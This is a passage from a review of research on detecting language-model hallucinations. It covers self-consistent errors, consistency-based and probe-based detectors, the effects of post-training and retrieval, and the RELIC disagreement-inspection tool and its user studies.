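| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
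| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Inconsistent errors fell by more than 60% between the 3B models and the largest ones. Self-consistent errors first rose sharply with model size, then fell somewhat or stayed level. On SciQ, a set of science questions, self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly across the whole range of sizes. Tan and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not remove these errors.

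Suppose a small model makes 200 self-consistent errors and 800 inconsistent ones, and a consistency check catches every inconsistent one. The check misses 200 of 1,000 errors, or 20%. If a larger model still makes 200 self-consistent errors but only 200 inconsistent ones, the same check misses 200 of 400, or 50%. People who use the larger model don't encounter more undetected errors, but the check is less useful to them because it catches a smaller share of the errors.

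Tan and colleagues suggest two causes, based on individual cases. The aluminium answer matches a misconception that appears on many blogs, which may have been in the training text. Another model confused two closely related ideas, repeatedly answering "new moon" instead of "full moon" when asked what kind of moon shows with the earth between the moon and the sun. Confirming either cause would require access to the full training data.

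### Detectors that do not count agreement

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The table shows AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
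|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Average token probability | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| P(True): the model judges its own answer | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.908 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.792 | 0.925 |

The result for semantic entropy follows from its definition, because errors that never vary score zero, the lowest possible value. The AUROC drops below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and so get higher scores than the repeated errors. The drop for token probability is also unsurprising, since a model is unlikely to give the same answer 16 times unless it assigns that answer a high probability.

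The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't force these detectors to fail. Across four models and both datasets, P(True) scored 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's own hidden states may not be enough to detect self-consistent errors. But the hidden states clearly contain some information about these errors, and far more than the samples do.

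A detector can have a good overall score even if it barely works on self-consistent errors. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.522, close to chance, on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors and 0.923 on the rest. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, and 21% of the errors were self-consistent, so the score for all of them together would be about 0.21 × 0.522 + 0.79 × 0.923 = 0.84, which is good by the usual standards.

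### Reading a second model's hidden states

Different models seldom share self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues measured how often five other models gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5 7B in every sample. The overlap ranged from 5.4%, for Llama 3.1 70B on TriviaQA, to 28.7%, for Qwen2.5 14B on SciQ.

These figures are much lower than the 60% and 42% that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, but they measure something different. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the other model answered correctly. They also required the other model to repeat the mistake in every sample, so the same wrong answer in 14 of 16 samples would not count. Two models will therefore agree on a wrong answer more often than the overlap suggests.

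The cross-model probe makes use of these differences. The verifier reads the question and the target model's answer, and a small classifier predicts from the verifier's hidden state whether the answer is wrong. A second classifier does the same with the target's own hidden state. If their scores are *s*(verifier) and *s*(target), the combined score is

score = (1 − *λ*) × *s*(target) + *λ* × *s*(verifier)

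where *λ* sets how much the verifier counts. Tan and colleagues chose it on separate validation data, but a fixed value of 0.5 also worked well. The verifier only has to read the answer once, whereas the methods of Zhang and colleagues and Xue and colleagues sample further answers from both models.

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866. Across all four target models and both datasets, the gain was 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different ones. Detection of inconsistent errors usually improved slightly too.

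Much of the gain seems to come from the factual knowledge stored in the verifier. With Qwen2.5 7B as the target on TriviaQA, the ordinary probe scored 0.866. Adding a 3B verifier raised the score to 0.871 with another Qwen model and 0.883 with a Llama model. A 72B Qwen verifier raised it to 0.938, and a 70B Llama verifier to 0.951. Using a verifier from a different family helped at both sizes, but using a larger one helped considerably more. Someone with access to the 70B model might reasonably use it to answer the question directly.

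The method also needs labelled answers for training and access to both models' hidden states. Setting *λ* to 1 would remove the need for the target's states, so a developer could in principle apply the method to a closed model.

### Errors that survive a change of prompt

Tan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied only the random draw. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) instead always took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, and changed the prompt in ways that should not affect the answer. They tested 16 open models on eight benchmarks of multiple-choice or true/false questions. Depending on the benchmark, they reordered the answer options, changed or reordered the worked examples before the question, or paraphrased the text.

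Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers. For *n* questions,

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σ *dₖ*, summed over the *n* questions

where *dₖ* is 1 if any two versions give different answers to question *k*, and 0 if all versions give the same one.

Accuracy can stay the same while ambiguity is high. If one prompt makes a model answer question A correctly and question B wrongly, and another prompt does the opposite, accuracy is 50% both times but both answers have changed. Ganesh and colleagues found a similar pattern on Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, when they asked each model the questions with the options in 20 orders. Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, but its answer changed on 60.5% of the questions. Ambiguity was 50% or higher for 11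 of the 16 models.

The measure is strict, because one different answer out of 20 counts as much as ten. It also depends on the kind of change. Reordering the options can expose a model's preference for a certain position or letter, which has little to do with medicine. For TruthfulQA, Ganesh and colleagues put the worked examples in 50 different orders, and ambiguity was only 14% to 23%. Most errors were stable across prompts, as expected from a benchmark built around misconceptions. For instance, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.

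More consistent answers were not always more accurate. On Med-HALT, Llama 3 8B changed its answer on 48% of the questions and was right 40% of the time. The Instruct version, which had gone through post-training, changed its answer on 31% of the questions but was right 35% of the time. One question concerned a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. The base model's choice of drug varied with the order of the options, so a doctor who asked twice might have noticed a problem. The Instruct version chose tetracycline each time, which has known risks in pregnancy.

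Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four detectors tracked correctness or consistency. For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores over right answers and over wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across models. They repeated the test for stable and unstable answers. The table shows how many detectors had a significant difference at the 5% level.

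| Benchmark | Right versus wrong answers | Stable versus unstable answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR (statements from Wikipedia) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The paper concludes that the detectors measure consistency, not correctness. The TruthfulQA results strongly support this conclusion, but it is too strong for the other two benchmarks, where most of the detectors distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The test shows only whether average scores differ, not how many errors a detector would catch. None of the four detectors compares repeated samples. The one named after SelfCheckGPT asks the model whether its chosen answer is correct, which is closer to P(True).

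### What retrieval does to consistency

Developers often try to reduce errors by having a program find relevant documents and add them to the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues tested this on Wiki-FACTOR and on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, using Wikipedia articles as the documents. With the articles added, more answers were both correct and stable. But many errors that had been stable began to vary with the wording, while fewer varying errors became stable.

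Part of the reason was that the search retrieved different documents for different paraphrases. On Wiki-FACTOR, this happened for 24–29% of the questions that a model answered correctly and stably, 42–46% of those with stable errors, and 69–75% of those with unstable answers. This explanation has less support on FEVER, where the search was so sensitive to wording that the three groups hardly differed.

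The extra inconsistency from retrieval can help a consistency check, although Ganesh and colleagues treat it as a drawback. One Wiki-FACTOR item concerned a bar owner named Tarracino. Without retrieval, Llama 3 8B Instruct mostly chose a statement that he retired in 1992. With retrieval, some paraphrases brought up a document giving the correct year, 1989, and the model changed its answer. The chance that two prompts would produce the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45, so a check could now detect a problem. On another item, the model's answer had been correct, but retrieval fetched unrelated documents for some paraphrases and the chance of agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.49, so a check would raise a false alarm.

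### Guesses that follow a pattern

The usual argument for consistency checks is that a model's guesses about rare facts should be scattered, because nothing points to one unknown birthday over another. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when something does point to a particular answer. For example, a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace.

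The researchers invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and trained small models on texts about half of them. Each surname had a matching value for an attribute, which a person with that surname received with probability *ρ*. Otherwise, the person received a random value. At *ρ* = 0, the surname doesn't help predict the city, so if there are 100 cities, a model asked about a person who wasn't in its training texts can only spread its guesses over all 100. At *ρ* = 0.9, it should give the matching city about 90% of the time.

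The researchers then tested whether detectors could tell answers about people in the training text from answers about people absent from it. The detectors used token probabilities, attention patterns or hidden states. Some worked well at *ρ* = 0, but all became much worse as *ρ* increased. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

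This experiment tests whether a detector can tell when a model is guessing rather than remembering, which is not quite the same as telling whether its answer is wrong. The unfamiliar people had no true birth city, so every answer about them counted as a hallucination. If they had been real people who followed the same pattern, a model that guessed the matching city would have been right about 90% of the time, and its confidence would have been justified. The harm would come in the other 10% of cases, where the person doesn't fit the pattern and the model is wrong but just as confident.

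A theorem in the paper gives a similar result for a much simpler learner. In one region of its data, 99% of the examples have the same label (+1 or −1). In another, the labels are random. As the training data grows, the learner's output for a new example approaches ±0.98 in the first region and 0 in the second. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 will therefore eventually flag new examples in the random region and pass those in the patterned region, including the 1% with the other label.

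Wang, Dong and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models by asking four of them, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, every SimpleQA question ten times. They estimated how strongly a question was associated with a model's answer from how often names in the two appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The ten answers agreed more often when the association was stronger. One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. A model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By this measure, the wrong answer was about eight times as strongly associated with "computer scientist" as the right one.

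On two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest associations. The researchers did not run these detectors on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. For those two models, they found that stronger associations went with more agreement among answers, which would also be expected when the associated answer is right.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, found that one class of hallucinations had hidden states that largely overlapped with those of factual answers, and standard detectors failed on it. Another class formed distinct clusters and was easy to detect. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. This may explain why the probes of Tan and colleagues lost accuracy on self-consistent errors.

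### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly at temperature 0 and in further samples. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, and the model got some of them wrong. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project, and in the other, a student called Bob, who only needs to pass a test, answers questions from his friend Alice.

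The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the confident side of the cut-off. These percentages are based on errors that an introduction had provoked on questions the model could answer, so they don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use.

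The confident errors recurred more often than chance would explain. When confidence was measured by semantic entropy, 7% to 27% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both, compared with 3% to 11% for random sets of errors of the same size. Of three methods for withholding doubtful answers, the one based on the diversity of repeated samples let the most errors through. Simhi and colleagues later reported that a probe did better than existing methods on these errors. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that some methods for reducing hallucinations perform well overall but fail disproportionately on these confident errors.

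A consistency check should detect these errors more easily than the aluminium answer. The model answers correctly without the introduction, so asking the bare question again would expose the contradiction, but repeating the full prompt would not.

### The effect of post-training

Simhi and colleagues also found that post-trained models were more confident in their errors. About 20% of Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of its Instruct version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

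Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this on a larger scale by comparing five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions. They called an error confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. For Qwen3 8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but three post-trained models given the same plain prompts as their base versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

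They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 0.7 for each confident error. In 68.4% of cases, the post-trained models gave the same wrong answer every time. The researchers also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones, barely better than guessing.

If the 0.51 score covers all errors, it is hard to reconcile with other results. Only about 10% of the post-trained models' mistakes were confident errors, and Tan and colleagues measured scores above 0.9 on the inconsistent errors of similar models. The researchers describe repeated sampling only for the confident errors, so the 0.51 may apply to those alone. In that case, it confirms that the check fails on confident errors but is little evidence of how well the check works in general.

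### Consistency between writing and judging

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) covers more recent systems, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but it measures a different kind of consistency. A model is asked to produce something with a given property, and then asked whether the result has that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. If it picks another option, it has contradicted itself.

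One study compared ten models' consistency with how often each reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After adjustment for scores on a medical exam, the more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116 (*p* = 0.036), so a rise of 0.1 in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

This is weak evidence against consistency checks on individual answers. The association holds across only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about it (*p* = 0.66). The result also depends heavily on one test, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that approves of most things would look consistent on this test, and might also leave safety warnings out of medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could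 not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. Their result is more relevant to developers who choose a model for its consistency and then let it review its own work.

### Are most errors arbitrary?

A model that guesses an answer may make the same wrong guess every time. For example, it may never have seen a person's birth city but consistently guess it from the surname. So even if models hallucinate mainly by guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, it does not follow that most errors are arbitrary and will change when someone asks the question again. Researchers therefore have to measure the share of errors that repeat, and existing measurements differ widely.

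| Models and task | What counts as a repeated error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, biographies (Sawczyn and colleagues) | A false fact with support from over 70% of 20 samples | 5% |
| Five post-trained models, trivia (Huang and colleagues) | A confident error with the same wrong answer in all ten samples | about 7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SQuAD (*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026)) | Identical output in all ten samples | about 12% |
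| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA (Tan and colleagues) | The same meaning in all 16 answers | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TriviaQA (Tan and colleagues) | The same meaning in all 16 answers | 32% |

The 7% is the share of errors in Huang and colleagues' study that were both confident and repeated, since about 10% of errors were confident and 68.4% of those repeated. The share of all errors that repeat is at least this high, because less confident errors can repeat too.

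Temperature accounts for some of the spread. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer with probability 0.9 at temperature 1 and the right one with probability 0.1. The chance that 15 samples are all wrong is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. Temperature 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which raises the probability of the wrong answer to 0.988 and the chance that all 15 samples are wrong to 83%. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so they probably classed as self-consistent many errors that would have varied at temperature 1, the setting Farquhar and colleagues used in their 2024 test of semantic entropy. But their definition also excludes errors that a model repeats in 15 of 16 answers, which most consistency checks would also miss.

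On short factual questions, most errors of small and medium-sized open models vary from sample to sample, which supports the view that their errors are mostly arbitrary. That view seems less secure for stronger models. The share of errors that were self-consistent rose with model size in both families that Tan and colleagues tested, and on the LSAT questions described earlier, frontier models repeated their few errors in all five samples. However, those were reasoning questions with a handful of answer options, and there were too few errors to estimate a share. Comparable counts on open factual questions are scarce for the leading models of 2026.

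## RELIC, a tool for inspecting disagreement between answers

*RELIC* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool for seeing how a model's answers to the same prompt differ. The user types a prompt and reads one answer, then can look up what 20 other answers contain on each point. The answers come from InstructGPT, the early OpenAI model that Manakul and colleagues call GPT-3. If the answer gives someone's birthplace, the user can see which other towns the model named and how often. Most consistency checks reduce the samples to a number, so a reader can tell from a poor score that the birthplace is doubtful but can't see the alternatives.

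### What five people needed

Before designing the tool, the research team watched five people, aged 25 to 33, check facts in OpenAI Playground, a web page for trying out models. The participants were a journalist, two doctoral students in business and two researchers in language technology. Each had to answer questions on three topics, such as the life of a famous person, using only text that the model generated. The team warned them that the model might invent things and encouraged them to generate more than one passage.

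The Playground can colour each word according to its token probability. Four of the five participants, including both language researchers, looked at these colours and concluded that they could not judge a statement by them. One pointed out that a low probability may reflect only a choice of wording, such as "footballer" instead of "football player". One participant still used the colours as a rough guide, taking a passage with many unlikely words as a sign that the model was making up facts.

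Comparing passages was also hard. Everyone generated up to five per question, but one participant could not compare more than three and said that, if given ten, they would still pick three at random. Another complained of having to go back and forth and memorise everything.

Checking only whether three passages all agree is a weak test. A false claim that the model makes half the time will appear in all three about one time in eight. In 20 passages it would typically appear about ten times, which makes the model's uncertainty obvious, but only if the reader can count how many passages contain the claim.

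The participants also had different rules for handling disagreement. Two trusted a claim to some extent if more passages supported it than contradicted it. A third rejected claims that appeared only occasionally, even if nothing contradicted them. A fourth rejected anything that another passage contradicted, but didn't mind if some passages left it out. Cheng and colleagues therefore decided to show separately how many passages supported, contradicted or didn't mention a claim, and to let users apply their own standards. They also decided to link every count to the sentences it was based on, and to mark the text itself, because participants had used the surrounding sentences to judge a claim.

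### From one answer to a list of alternatives

The program works in five steps:

1. InstructGPT splits the displayed answer into atomic claims. One sentence about the footballer Rodrigo Hernández produces five, including that he is Spanish and that he plays for Manchester City.
2. InstructGPT turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
3. A small question-answering model searches the displayed answer and every sample for a reply to that question. It returns the words it finds, such as "Spanish", "from Spain" or "Portuguese", or nothing if it finds no reply.
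4. An NLI model compares the replies, each with the question attached. A reply joins a cluster only if it and every member of the cluster entail each other.
5. The program counts the samples in each cluster and labels the cluster as equal to the original claim, supporting it, contradicting it or neutral.

Semantic entropy uses similar clusters but reports only a measure of their spread, while RELIC shows the clusters themselves to the user. The labels in step 5 also capture partial agreement. "Spanish" entails "European", so a sample containing "Rodrigo is Spanish" supports the claim that he is European, but a sample containing only "Rodrigo is European" is neutral on whether he is Spanish.

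Some generated questions don't address the main point of a claim, so the program also filters the replies. Read literally, the published pseudocode would discard every reply that contradicts a claim from the displayed answer, and users most need to see those replies. But the paper's example keeps "Portuguese" as an alternative to "Spanish", so the working software presumably applies the filter only to the reply from the displayed answer.

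RELIC also measures a claim's support without using questions. The NLI model checks whether each whole sample entails the claim, and the support is the share of samples that do. Bouchard and colleagues later tested nearly the same score, but averaged the entailment probabilities instead of counting the samples that entail the claim.

A list of alternatives can help a user see why samples disagree, which a low score alone cannot do. In one of the paper's examples, one sample describes Rodrigo as a footballer in Manchester, another as a footballer at Atlético Madrid, and a third as a Costa Rican actor and musician. Many people are called Rodrigo, so the samples may describe different ones, though Cheng and colleagues present the disagreement as a sign that the model is unreliable. A user who sees the alternatives can suspect that the name is ambiguous and ask a more precise question.

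### The interface

RELIC draws a short bar above each keyword in the displayed answer. A keyword is usually a noun or noun phrase that answered one of the generated questions. The blue part of the bar shows the share of samples that support the keyword, the orange part shows the share that contradict it, and the empty part shows the share in which the program found no reply.

Clicking a keyword opens a list of alternatives, each with a bar showing how many samples contain it. If the user picks one, a side panel shows only the samples that contain it and highlights the relevant sentences. A separate panel lists the atomic claims and how many samples support, contradict or are neutral on each.

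The researchers also considered drawing the bars over the words themselves, but longer words would have stood out more for no good reason. They rejected small pie charts because thin slices are hard to see. Colour and position still don't help people who use screen readers. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) addresses this problem for blind and low-vision users of AI image descriptions.

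When RELIC misses information worth checking, the user can select any stretch of text, and RELIC proposes a question about it and searches the samples for replies. Users can also edit the answer and have RELIC check the new version. For example, someone who doubts a date might replace it with one from the list of alternatives and see whether the bar turns blue.

### The test on labelled biographies

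Cheng and colleagues tested the support measure on biographies from an existing dataset, in which human annotators had labelled each atomic claim as true, false or irrelevant. They left out the irrelevant claims, drew 20 more samples for each biography from the model that had written it, and calculated support for every remaining claim.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 181 | 157 |
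| Average number of claims per biography | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Claims labelled true | 44% | 59% |
| Claims labelled false | 42% | 31% |
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.764 |
| Mean support for true claims | 56.4% | 62.5% |
| Mean support for false claims | 15.6% | 27.8% |

On average, about 11 of the 20 samples therefore supported a true claim from InstructGPT, and about three supported a false one. For ChatGPT, the averages were between 12 and 13 for true claims and between five and six for false ones. ChatGPT made fewer errors but repeated them in more of its samples. The AUROC for ChatGPT is similar to those Bouchard and colleagues later found for newer models.

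The scores of true claims varied widely, and many were low. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a claim supported by more than half the samples is unlikely to be false, but one with little support may still be true, as with SelfCheckGPT and FactSelfCheck.

Three extra samples were enough for an AUROC above 0.80 on InstructGPT's biographies, and each further sample added less. So the participants who stopped at three passages lost less information than the number of passages they skipped would suggest. A program can easily make the 78 comparisons needed to check 26 claims against three passages, but doing so by hand is exhausting.

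The test measures how well whole samples support a claim, but not the accuracy of the generated questions and the replies to them, which the keyword bars and lists of alternatives depend on. The 0.856 may overstate the accuracy of the bars, since a question-based method did worse than entailment in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues. But that method had the model answer each question afresh, while RELIC looks for answers in existing samples, so its bars may do better.

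### False claims with the most support

The researchers then examined by hand the 10% of claims labelled false that had the highest support, where the check appeared to be most wrong. There were 171 such claims from InstructGPT and 129 from ChatGPT.

Many of these claims turned out to be true. The annotators had mislabelled 80 of the 171 InstructGPT claims (47%) and 92 of the 129 ChatGPT claims (71%). The AUROCs in the table use the original labels, so they probably understate how well the method works, especially for ChatGPT. However, the researchers did not recheck well-supported claims labelled true, and any mistakes there would have made the method look more accurate than it is.

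That left 91 real errors from InstructGPT and 37 from ChatGPT.

| Type of error | Example | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | The model calls the political activist Zamfir Arbore a musician | 40 | 6 |
| Wrong number | It puts the birth of the actor Chadwick Boseman in 1977 instead of 1976 | 14 | 7 |
| Out of date | It has the footballer Mauro Icardi at Inter Milan after his move to Galatasaray | 6 | 4 |
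| Vague claim | It credits the actor Song Kang with "several films" | 17 | 11 |
| Other detail | It calls Marie Alexandrine Becker French, though she was Belgian | 14 | 9 |

Cheng and colleagues describe the vague claims as mostly or fully true but hard to verify. Without them, only 26 of ChatGPT's 129 most consistent "errors" (one in five) were clearly wrong, and 74 of InstructGPT's 171. Anyone who uses a dataset like this to count self-consistent errors should check the labels first, because labelling mistakes are likely to be more common among the claims a model repeats most.

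These types of error call for different precautions from the user. When a model describes the wrong person, the whole biography is unreliable, and a wrong profession is often a sign of this mistake. Out-of-date facts are a risk for anything that changes, such as a player's club, and even a model that has learned its training text perfectly will repeat them.

Some other mistakes resemble the guesses by association described in the previous section. InstructGPT consistently gave Nashville, the capital of Tennessee, as John Estes's hometown, but he came from Ripley, a much smaller town in the same state. Cheng and colleagues note that the model sometimes names a relatively popular place instead of the true one.

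### The birthplace of Don Featherstone

The paper describes how one participant, under the alias David, used the tool on a biography of Don Featherstone, the American sculptor who designed the pink plastic flamingo. David was asked to imagine he was writing an essay about funny sculptures, and to check and correct InstructGPT's answer. On a first reading, he found the text coherent and reasonable. He then saw from the bars that some keywords, including "American" and "Union Products" (Featherstone's employer), had strong support, while others had large orange sections or were nearly empty.

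He began with the birth year, which the answer gave as 1936. The alternatives ranged from 1920 to 1933, but more than half of the samples supported 1936, so he kept it. The words about the flamingo had no bar. When he selected them, RELIC proposed the question "What is Don Featherstone known for?" The replies used different wording but all mentioned the flamingo, so he kept that too.

The birthplace was harder to judge. The answer gave Leominster, Massachusetts, which had most of the support, and only one sample supported Worcester, another city in the state. But David noticed that "Worcester" also appeared in the name of a school among the alternatives for Featherstone's education, and thought this made Worcester more likely. He decided he could be sure only of the state, so he shortened the sentence to say that Featherstone was born in Massachusetts.

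The majority was wrong about the town. According to The Irish Times' *Don Featherstone, creator of the plastic flamingo, dies*, an obituary from the New York Times, Featherstone was born in Worcester on 25 January 1936 and graduated from the school of the Worcester Art Museum. Union Products made its lawn ornaments in Leominster, and the model may well have picked that town because the training text so often mentions it alongside his name. The majority was right about the year, but David could not tell from the bars that one majority deserved more trust than the other.

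His shortened sentence was true, and two participants in the study made the same edit. The edit works because samples that disagree about a detail may agree on something broader. All the suggested birthplaces were in Massachusetts, so the state had more support than any one town. However, the reader no longer learns the town.

The same approach failed on another sentence, which claimed that Featherstone had entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2007. David deleted the year because it had little support, and left the rest. Another participant changed "2007" to "2000s", since all the alternatives were later than 2000. But Featherstone does not appear among the Hall's inductees. The honour that The Irish Times mentions is a 1996 Ig Nobel Prize, a satirical award. The samples disagreed about the date of the induction but agreed that it had happened, so the check drew attention to the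 date instead of the larger error. Cheng and colleagues describe both edits without noting that the induction was false.

David also kept an unsupported claim that Featherstone had created the flamingo "after much trial and error". Nineteen of the 20 samples supported the basic facts in the sentence containing it, but none supported the trial and error. He believed it anyway because it made sense. It may be true, since The Irish Times reports that Featherstone couldn't easily get a live flamingo and worked from photographs. But invented details usually make sense too, so a user who overrules the check whenever a claim sounds plausible will keep many of them.

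### The ten-person study

David was one of ten participants, aged 25 to 54, in the main user study. All had used language models, and half used them almost daily. After a demonstration, each checked the Featherstone biography while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

All ten participants said that with an ordinary chat interface they would never ask the same question several times to compare the answers. With RELIC they were more willing to look at other samples. Nine of them named the keyword bars and alternatives as the most useful part. Four rarely used the list of claims, and one of these said the highlighted text took almost all their attention.

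Participants had more trouble selecting text to ask about, and four selected the wrong words at first. One wanted to know when Featherstone created the flamingo but selected the description of the event instead of "1957", so RELIC produced a question about something else.

Everyone relied mainly on the number of supporting samples, but like the first five participants, they disagreed about how to treat claims that samples didn't mention. Two removed anything that most samples left out. Another wanted strong support for concrete facts but accepted minor details if nothing contradicted them. A fourth would be stricter for a serious report. Two people can therefore see the same bar and make opposite decisions, and the study doesn't show whose rule works better.

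Half of the participants also used the context. One accepted the birth year because it gave Featherstone a plausible age at the main events of his career. This check can catch an impossible date, but all the dates come from the same model, and an invented career can be coherent.

The participants rated the tool on a seven-point scale:

| Question | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
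| Easy to use | 5.70 | 1.00 |
| Easy to learn | 5.70 | 1.27 |
| Enjoyable to use | 5.90 | 0.94 |
| Confident when using it | 4.60 | 1.36 |

The confidence rating is only slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, and with ten people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute the modest rating partly to inexperience and expect confidence to rise with practice. The rating may also have been sensible, since the participants had just seen how often the model's answers contradict each other and had no way to find out which was right. Greater confidence would be an improvement only if their decisions also became more accurate.

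Cheng and colleagues write that their approach helps users better verify generated text, but the study cannot establish this. No comparison group checked the same biography unaided or with a search engine. The study also used only one biography, so even a large effect might have come from something peculiar to Featherstone. The researchers report what participants did and how they felt, but not how many false claims participants removed or how many true ones they lost. The evidence shows that people can learn the tool quickly and that it changes how they read an answer. Measuring accuracy takes comparative experiments, which the next section covers. Outside researchers can't easily run one with RELIC, because the project page lists both the code and the demo as work in progress.

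Such an experiment should check whether editing leads users to adopt the model's mistakes. One participant's favourite activity was changing the text and watching the bars, and they "felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue". A blue bar means that the edited text agrees with the model's other answers, so a user who keeps editing until every bar is blue will end up with the model's most common version of the story, including its most common mistakes. If someone who knew Featherstone's history corrected "Leominster" to "Worcester", the new check would show one supporting sample and many contradictions.

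### Requests for outside sources

Three of the ten participants wanted evidence from outside the model's samples. One had seen models make errors confidently and would not fully trust even a consistent answer. Another suggested comparing answers from different language models on the same topic. Cheng and colleagues think their algorithm could use such evidence, because it needs only a set of texts to search, and these could be encyclopedia articles or another model's answers. They expect this would complicate the display, because users would also need to see where each piece of evidence came from.

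For the Featherstone biography, a single obituary would have settled the birthplace. RELIC would still have helped find the doubtful birth year and school, but a user who looked up only the keywords with orange bars might never have checked Leominster or the Hall of Fame. It therefore makes sense to look up the important claims whatever colour their bars are, and to use the bars to decide which minor claims to look up as well.

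*FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) describes a later tool that is closer to what these participants asked for. The tool breaks a generated text into claims and shows evidence from the web for each one. It is slow because it calls language models several times in sequence. Those models can also make mistakes, so the interface shows the intermediate steps for users to inspect.

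## How people judge answers when they see several of them

RELIC's study did not measure whether showing disagreement improves people's judgement. To find out, researchers have to count the true answers that people reject as well as the false ones, because a display that makes readers doubt everything leads them to reject both.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong answer from an AI system. Under-reliance is rejecting a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help and saw far more over-reliance than under-reliance. Participants' final answers matched ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

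Agreement with a model's advice doesn't always show that a person relied on it, since some people would have given the same answer unaided. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, therefore asked people to answer alone first, then showed them a model's advice and asked again. The informative cases are those where the first answer conflicts with the advice, because the person then has to decide which to trust.

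### One, two or three passages

The most direct experiment on showing several answers comes from Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*. They began by looking at how ChatGPT's answers to the same question differ. They took 20 questions from TruthfulQA, the set built around misconceptions, and got further answers by repeating the question, rewording it, or asking whether the first answer was correct. The differences in the resulting 60 pairs fell into five types:

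- The main answers differ, and so do all the supporting details.
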